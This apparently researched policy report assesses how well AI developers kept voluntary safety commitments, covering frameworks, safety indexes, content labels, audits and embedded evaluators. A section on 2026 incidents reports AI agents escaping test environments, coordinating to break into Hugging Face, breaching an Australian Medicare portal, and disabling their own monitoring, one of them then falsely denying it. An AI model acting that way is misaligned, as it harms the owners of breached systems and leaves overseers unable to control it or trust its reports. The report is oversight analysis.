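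The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024 and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its staff. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI kept its promise to red-team the model, because it had not promised to test for any particular length of time.

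The two assessments sometimes conflict. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, but the researchers, using evidence up to the end of the same year, gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders. OpenAI may have widened its programme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards. A more exact commitment would have made it easier to tell which.

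### The promise to publish a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because a company either has published a safety framework or hasn't. Four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework for severe risks, although xAI's was still a draft. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and SaferAI both list the remaining six, including Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, as missing a framework. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had kept the promise.

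In December 2025, METR's list still had the same eight companies. xAI had finished its draft by then, so METR was keeping the list up to date, but none of the companies that missed the deadline had caught up. The companies that kept the promise did so before the deadline or close to it. The others apparently felt little pressure to follow once the deadline had passed.

At least two of the eight companies had still not published a framework in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, found none from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The index does not cover the other six. Mistral signed the EU code, so it may have written a framework for the EU's AI Office, but at Seoul it promised to publish one.

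Mistral and Z.ai are more important omissions than Inflection because they are still competing to build powerful models. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff before the Seoul summit, so Inflection had little frontier work left for a framework to cover.

The companies promised to implement their frameworks as well as publish them. Two years after Seoul, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that most of the measures in their frameworks were in operation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still implementing theirs. These are the companies' own descriptions. A company can also carry out its whole framework without committing to much, as SaferAI's low scores showed.

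Companies sometimes test their models without publishing the results. Signatories to the separate Chinese commitments of December 2024 promised to assess their models' safety before release, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one signatory, DeepSeek, had tested its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not disclose the results. It may have kept its promise, but outsiders cannot tell how good the tests were or whether the company acted on the results.

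### Changing a promise before breaking it

In Seoul, AI companies promised to stop work on any model that stayed above their own risk thresholds, with no exception for what competitors were doing. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Some now make a pause depend on whether rivals take similar precautions. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

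A company can replace its policy without formally breaking it. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more starting with version 3.0 in February 2026. Many of the revisions may be improvements, but someone who compares Anthropic's conduct only with the latest version will miss any promise that Anthropic has removed. A fair check also requires comparing conduct with the original promise and judging whether the company gave a good reason for the change.

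Anthropic argued that one company gains little by stopping alone. That is a serious argument for revising the policy, but it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Because the commitment was unilateral, the main challenge was to keep it whatever competitors did.

### Missing and late safety reports

In the White House commitments, companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, with the results of safety tests. In 2025, three leading developers released models without such a report or published it late.

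| Model | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A short report followed about three weeks after release | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI released it without a safety report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | A report followed in August | None at the time of release |

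Google's explanation is weak because the public could use the model from the first day, and calling it experimental did not make it harder to misuse. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

OpenAI has a better case in everyday language, since it already had more capable models than GPT-4.1. But the commitments it signed in 2023 covered models more powerful than those on the market at the time, when GPT-4 was already available, and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4. OpenAI could still argue that the release was not "significant", a word the commitments don't define. xAI never signed the White House list, so only its Seoul promise to be open about safety applied.

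A delay of a few weeks can make a report much less useful. Before the model is released, an outside expert who spots a gap in the tests can still ask the company to fill it. After that, millions of people may already be using the model, and if its weights are public, the company can't withdraw it.

California's frontier AI law has made some of these commitments mandatory. Zhang and colleagues explain that large developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. Their record in 2025 is therefore a better guide to how they treat voluntary commitments than their record since.

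### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, grades developers roughly twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

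The table also includes the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, and grades for three of the six areas.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Score, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | B− | D+ |
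| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | D− | F |

The best companies did far better at sharing information than at "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could escape human control. Reviewers found no credible plan at any company for controlling much more capable systems. They gave the top three companies some credit, mainly for their research.

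Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, but the changes among the highest scorers are too small to mean much. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points in falling from a C+ to a C. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The larger falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss, as is Meta's improvement, which followed a fuller safety framework.

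The panel found that no company had run a trial of whether the flagship model under review helped people do something dangerous, although Anthropic had run one on an earlier model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Companies that promised outside red-teaming may therefore have kept the promise too late to protect against the risks from internal use that now worry evaluators.

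The index measures how safe a company's practices seem to be, not whether it keeps its commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, so they didn't break them by not having frameworks. A company that reveals little also gets a poor grade, whether its practices are bad or just secret. And the institute gives credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised that called for a ban on superintelligence, though a company could reasonably refuse to do either.

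Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of action against extreme AI risks. Their harsh grades for existential safety partly reflect how large they think the danger is, and someone who thought it remote might give higher grades on the same evidence. Simpler facts, such as whether a company has published a framework or a whistleblowing policy, do not depend on the reviewers' views.

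Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models stop a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The second point is a fair criticism of concentrated power, but neither point explains why Mistral has not published the framework it promised, since Meta and Nvidia have both written frameworks and also released open models.

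### The election accord

AI companies have also made commitments outside frontier risk. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord in Munich to combat deceptive AI content about elections. The signatories made eight commitments, including to develop tools for tracing AI-generated content, detect deceptive content on their platforms, work with civil society and be open with the public about their efforts.

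The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories had reported a year later. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, looked at three occasions on which companies could describe their progress:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories. About 85 per cent gave him some information.
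- In September 2024 the accord's website published progress updates. Fewer than half of the companies supplied one.
- In December 2024 the Brennan Center itself asked all 27 for more information, and twelve responded.

Only six companies responded on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across those occasions, the reports covered an average of 66 per cent of the commitments. The reviewers rated each company on its best answer and excused it from commitments that did not apply to its business. For example, a chip designer did not need a policy on deceptive videos. Even with this generous method, the reviewers often found too little detail to say that a company had fully kept a commitment.

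The answers varied widely in quality. Google told Warner about its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation but described no particular measure. An outsider can check whether Google paid the money, but there is very little in X's statement to check.

The Brennan Center did not verify any of these claims, so its review shows how well companies reported, not how well they protected elections. According to the review, there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. That does not show that the accord worked, because deceptive content might have had little effect on the results even without it. Still, a company that promised openness and then ignored repeated requests for information broke at least that promise.

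### Which promises do companies keep?

Companies might keep the promises that cost least, the ones that help their business, or the ones that outsiders can see. The table rates some of the promises on cost, benefit and visibility. These ratings are rough judgements.

| Promise | How many kept it | Cost | Commercial benefit | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 | Low | High | Yes |
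| Join a forum on safety | 16 of 16 | Low | Some | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 | Moderate | Some | Yes |
| Reward outsiders for finding flaws | 8 of 16, at least in part | Low | Some | Yes |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 of 16 | Moderate | Little | Yes |
| Red-team for every listed danger | 2 of 16 | High | Little | Partly |
| Stop if a model is too dangerous | Four leading developers weakened it | Very high | None | Rarely |

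Visibility is the hardest of the three to test, because researchers who rely on public evidence can't confirm that a company kept a promise unless its actions are visible. Companies may have kept some of the less visible promises more often than the table suggests. But visibility clearly isn't enough to make companies keep a promise. Reports on capabilities and on safety evaluations are equally public, yet all sixteen companies published reports on what their models can do and only five published reports on their safety evaluations.

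Cost explains some of that gap, since a company has to pay to run safety evaluations before it can report them. Companies also backed away from pausing because they could fall behind competitors. But cost does not explain why Apple, IBM and Nvidia all scored zero on bounties, since a bounty programme is cheap for companies of their size.

Commercial benefit is the explanation that best fits the pattern. A description of a model's abilities also advertises it, while a safety evaluation may embarrass the company or be used against it in a lawsuit. The good scores for labelling images and sound fit too, because six of the eight companies that made such models sat on the steering committee of a group that writes the industry's labelling standard, so they had promised something they were already developing together. Commercial benefit doesn't explain every result, though. Teaching the public about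 AI would cost little and improve a company's image, but none of the sixteen companies met that indicator.

Sharing warnings with other developers should also be commercially useful, but it is unclear how much companies have done so. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had successfully shared information under their 2025 agreement. The Future of Life Institute notes, however, that the Forum did not say which companies had shared what.

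Whether companies answer questions about their commitments also seems to depend on who asks. Nearly twice as many signatories of the election accord answered Warner as answered the Brennan Center, although both asked how the companies had kept the same promises. This may be because a senator can call executives to a hearing and write laws, while a research institute can only publish that they did not reply. Some companies may also have lost interest by December, after the American election was over.

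## Do the schemes change what companies do?

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does, so a good compliance record does not show that the promise had any effect. People who argue that the schemes work most often cite figures from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which found large differences between groups of signatories.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
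|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |
| First signatories, July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Second group, September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |

Even the lowest-scoring Forum member did better than every company outside the Forum. This does not by itself show that joining the Forum, or signing early, makes a company behave better.

### Why the gaps do not show an effect

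The two gaps reflect almost the same comparison, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, less than the average for companies that signed later. This is weak evidence that signing early does little by itself, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff by the time it was scored.

About 3 points of the Forum members' 34-percentage-point lead over the other companies come from how the researchers scored one of the 30 indicators. It covered whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded it largely for Forum membership. All six members got the point, but only one of the ten other companies did.

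Much of the rest probably existed before anyone joined. The Forum admits only frontier developers that already show a commitment to safety, and such companies tend to have safety teams and publish long reports on their models. Palantir and Salesforce are in a different business, and some of the promises barely applied to them. Amazon and Meta each scored 26 points more than the average outsider, although they had joined the Forum in May 2024, only seven months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The Forum's technical reports are unlikely to have produced that gap so quickly. In the chemical industry, too, members' apparent lead disappeared once researchers accounted for which companies had joined.

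Isolating the effect of joining would require comparing how members and similar outsiders changed over the same period, as researchers did for chemical certification. Suppose, using invented starting scores, that members rose from 66 to 74 per cent and similar outsiders from 35 to 41. Members gained 8 points and outsiders 6, so joining would explain only 2 points of the final 33-point gap.

Someone could estimate the real starting scores, because the scoring criteria are public and most company documents are dated. But companies delete old pages, which would make their early conduct look worse than it was and exaggerate any improvement. Finding similar companies that hadn't signed is even harder, because most leading American developers had signed by September 2023, and xAI, the main exception, can't serve as a control group by itself.

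The researchers recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each promise, partly to show whether they had changed their behavior. A company's own account of what it would have done without the promises is weak evidence, but outsiders could check a dated list of new projects and delayed releases.

### Costly acts that a rule might explain

Researchers can also look for burdensome steps that companies took just when a rule called for them. The Seoul commitments provide a modest example. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published a safety framework, or a draft of one, in the first two weeks of February 2025, when the deadline fell. Little except the deadline seems likely to explain why four competitors published the same kind of document within days of one another. The deadline therefore seems to have changed what the companies published, rather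 than how they built their models.

The stronger filters that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are better evidence of a change in conduct. The company added them, at some cost, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold set in advance. It had other reasons to want a filter, since it sells to businesses that value its reputation for safety, which an attack planned with Claude could ruin. But those reasons do not fully explain why it required the stronger protection for Opus 4 and not for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model it released on the same day. The threshold does, although a careful company without a written policy might have made the same distinction.

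Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that its main worry was many people getting answers from an unguarded model, which a jailbreak would allow more easily than a theft would. That is plausible, but a company struggling to meet the old standard could have given the same reason.

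In July 2025 OpenAI applied its own stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, again without proof that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Both companies may have been following their frameworks, or they may have seen their models becoming more useful to would-be attackers and would have added safeguards anyway. Comparing them with an equally capable developer that had no framework would help show which explanation is right, but the developers without one, such as Mistral and Z.ai, had weaker models and so less reason to add safeguards.

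### A threshold and a delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to interpret. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI advances as much in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two and automation is plausibly part of the reason.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold in its earlier policy, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). In July it changed the definition so that AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not count.

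METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then examined the company's case with access to extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Four days after that review came out, Anthropic published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

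Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer also be able to protect its models from the best-resourced states, but does not promise to do so if others don't.

Yet on 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it might extend the delay in January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had taken two other costly steps: holding back some general releases because its misuse filters were not good enough, and restricting its own staff's use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier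 model to address security*).

These decisions look like a framework at work, except that Anthropic had removed its promise to pause nine months earlier. The policy now says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its commitments do not cover. It evidently could pause without a promise, and several other things may have encouraged it to do so:

- Its shares had begun trading that month, and they rose about 7 per cent after the announcement. Investors apparently did not think the delay would cost much, though shares can move for other reasons.
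- More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.
- House Democrats, who had just won a majority, had promised to make AI regulation a priority, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in the essay that announced the delay.
- AI models had broken out of test environments at several companies over the summer, although Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

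Anthropic reassigned more people than a publicity exercise would have required. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so the company is volunteering less than a quarter of the wait it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

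Amodei thinks such examples change the rest of the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice. He offers no data, but OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's. If companies copy one another, comparing members of a scheme with outsiders will underestimate its effect, because the outsiders improve as well.

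### How the frameworks have changed

A rule in a framework can restrain a company only while the company keeps it. Anthropic publishes a log of revisions to its framework, so outsiders can follow the changes in detail.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards | Tests at least every six months instead of three; a sixfold safety margin in tests; automatic safeguards for models able to copy themselves |
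| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping states to develop weapons | A promise to define tests for the next danger level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing of substance | Protection against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | The promise to pause; some security measures became recommendations for the industry |
| 3.2, April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the trust that oversees Anthropic's mission | Nothing of substance |
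| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report | Full risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mainly clarified or redefined thresholds.

The additions mostly require Anthropic to write and disclose more, while several deletions removed limits on what it could do. Disclosure can restrain a company indirectly. METR, for example, could question Anthropic's conclusion about its July models only because it had a risk report to review. GovAI also points out that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic mainly gave up promises about future models, which are likely to be the most dangerous.

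Anthropic changed some of its rules after failing to follow them. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four shortfalls, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it doubled the permitted interval in the next version. In another case, it had not designed the tests to provide the required sixfold safety margin, and it dropped that requirement from the next version because nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. It had also left out some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model under test, and it began to track such gaps. The fourth shortfall concerned an ambiguity about replacing test tasks, which it clarified.

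Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, and rushed tests every three months may well have been worse than thorough ones every six. The policy also seems to have influenced its staff, since they would hardly have noticed a three-day delay if nobody had been watching the deadline. But a rule that the company loosens after breaking it restrains the company much less than a fixed one.

The new roadmap has a related problem, because two of its goals probably covered work that was already well under way when Anthropic set them. It had met both by 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, by launching some research projects and finishing an internal report. A harder goal was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment,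 it achieved this with an automated system in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so this goal may have pushed it further than it would otherwise have gone.

### Was the promise to pause ever unconditional?

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he accepted that people could easily have read the policy as binding.

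A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise to him as depending on competitors. He considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to revise its policy, but the critic has the better argument about what the promise meant. Almost any company can revise its own policy. If that made every promise conditional, outsiders could learn nothing from any framework about what a company would do under pressure.

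The current version states its conditions openly. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety in two situations:

1. Anthropic has a clear lead, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then do at least as well as they do.

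Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second promise also depends on information that Anthropic may not have. If Larkfield and Tarnbrook, the two invented developers, both adopted this clause and kept their safeguards secret, each could truthfully say it had no strong evidence about the other, so neither would have to wait, even if both were willing to.

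By contrast, a third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces and that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic need not delay a model to do so.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It added several research categories, such as models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it would handle it through its usage rules and other policies. Under a new clause, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether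 it has met them.

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and major revisions in February and September 2025. The revisions added recommended security levels for each threshold, an approach to models that might deceive their developers, and a threshold for harmful manipulation. In the February version, Google also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

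OpenAI dropped manipulation as a severe risk five months before Google DeepMind added it. If the companies had based their frameworks only on the science, they would probably have moved in the same direction. Each seems to have had considerable freedom to decide what counted as a severe risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some revisions had weakened companies' commitments, and noted that a stated risk tolerance would make any later weakening visible. A company that writes only "severe" or "acceptable" can become more tolerant of risk without changing its framework's wording. Anthropic's change log partly addresses this by showing readers which sentences have changed, but it cannot show changes in how the company interprets wording that stays the same.

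### Content labels, which outsiders can test

Most of these rules govern work inside a company. But anyone can test the promise to mark AI-generated content by making an image, posting it online and seeing whether a label appears.

Many companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under it, a program that creates an image attaches a signed record of how the image was made, and a social media platform can read the record and show users a label. Of the White House signatories that made image or sound models, only Apple and Stability AI were outside the coalition's steering committee at the end of 2024, and Apple scored zero on all four indicators for marking content.

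Adobe, Microsoft and others founded the coalition in 2021, so the White House commitments of 2023 cannot have prompted them. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta joined the committee in 2024. The commitments may have encouraged them, but so may that year's elections, the accord on election content and the labelling duties in the EU's AI Act.

Even where companies have adopted the standard, people often do not see labels. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025), Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on the largest platforms, which correctly labelled about 30 per cent of them. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own tools. That autumn, The Washington Post uploaded one video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice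 in the description.

The results are poor partly because a label has to survive several steps. The tool must attach the record, the record must survive editing and uploading, and the platform must read it and display a label. If each of these three steps worked 70 per cent of the time, users would see a label on only

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 per cent

of AI-made posts. The White House list covered only the first step, and the companies that made the tools did fairly well at it. The commitment may therefore have changed what those companies did without helping most of the people it was supposed to help. Both tests date from 2025, and platforms may have improved since.

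### What the rules did in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents like the summer's escapes from test environments. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

OpenAI had a safety framework, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. These measures did not prevent the 19 cases. They may have prevented others, though nobody can count those. The early pledges included little about containing models during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of test that the commitments encourage. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating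 with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The record on detection is mixed. In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. To its credit, OpenAI found out in both cases, but agents that can weaken their own monitoring may also have done things that nobody noticed, so the 19 published cases are a minimum.

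Disclosure failed most clearly in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, who considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it waited at least two months to tell the government; if it did not know until September, its monitoring had missed the intrusion for at least that long. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for companies to warn the owner of a system that their AI had entered. The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents, but the reports go to the EU's AI Office, which is of little help to the Australian government.

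OpenAI's list of 19 cases went beyond what those two pledges required. OpenAI may have published it partly out of a commitment to openness, but the Hugging Face break-in was already public, so it had less to lose by being candid than a company with no known incidents. A competitor that publishes nothing can look safer than OpenAI even if its agents behave worse. Voluntary disclosure will keep penalising the most open companies until all developers report the same kinds of incident by the same deadline.

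The list could still become useful evidence about whether self-governance works. The signatories of the September accord must have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, and OpenAI has already published a dated record of what its agents did before then. If it keeps reporting on the same terms, researchers will be able to compare its conduct before and after a rule took effect, which they cannot do with the White House scores. They will have to interpret the incident counts carefully, because better monitoring would find more incidents even if the agents were behaving better.

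## Do outside checks and legal penalties make the schemes work better?

An outside evaluator has shown that one leading developer's public account of its progress was more reassuring than its private one. But companies still largely decide who checks them, what the checkers can see and how much the public can read. Legal penalties could take some of those decisions away from companies. Companies could also respond to penalties by promising less, and the new laws have so far produced little evidence either way.

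### How to check a single promise

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could find out whether a company follows its own framework. Such a review would not show whether the framework, even if followed perfectly, would keep people safe.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has promised to keep the safety case for each model accurate after release. The reviewer lists every commitment in Larkfield's framework, including this one. "Accurate" is hard to check, so Larkfield, or a firm it hires, turns the promise into controls, which are specific routines that either exist or don't. The five controls below come from Homewood and colleagues, but the evidence and results are invented.

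| Control | Evidence the reviewer gathers | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Two staff members monitor the safety case | Job descriptions; interviews with both | Yes |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol; the log of a real alarm | Yes |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Forty complaints picked at random | No: nobody had read twelve of them |
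| Staff review the threats every quarter | Dated minutes | No: one review is missing |
| Staff discuss the safety case after each release | Meeting notes compared with the list of releases | Yes |

Larkfield has three of the five controls in place, so the reviewer might grade it "partially compliant" and recommend a fix for each lapse. Larkfield then decides whether to publish nothing, only the fact that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues also discuss having the company decide beforehand which releases it would delay if it failed the review.

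The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. Larkfield could pass the last one with five-minute meetings at which nobody reads the safety case. Random checks also miss things. If staff skipped the meeting after one release in ten, a reviewer who checked ten releases from a long list would fail to notice with a probability of

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

Better evidence costs more and exposes more secrets. The cheapest reviews rely on organisation charts and board minutes, which might show that Larkfield appointed two monitors but not whether they do the work. Interviews, internal messages and tests of the models can show that. But staff may keep quiet because they fear their managers or a lawsuit, and reviewers may leak what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside firms at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

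No type of firm is ideal for carrying out reviews. The big accounting firms know how to run a review and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation organisations such as METR have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm hire an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor.

### How sure can an auditor be?

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matched the best practice of January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the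 risks of the company as a whole.

Audits at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even a second-level audit could therefore miss deliberate deception by a company.

They also want audit findings to expire once the facts behind them change. For example, if an auditor approves a model in March and the company updates it four times by June, the approval does not cover the June version.

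### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. The tests also reveal little about how a company monitors its models or responds when one misbehaves.

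In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to give a team of embedded assessors nearly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Both companies have since given outsiders access, but on quite different terms.

| Assessor | Who pays | What the assessor can see | Who publishes | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | METR has traditionally taken no fees from developers | Nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk team | METR, with no Anthropic veto | Non-public information |
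| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | The newest models and their safeguards | No common standard yet | No common standard yet |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Apollo Research, in two reports | Confidential information; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm |
| METR, at OpenAI | Unclear | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR | Confidential information |
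| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models | Goodfire, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |
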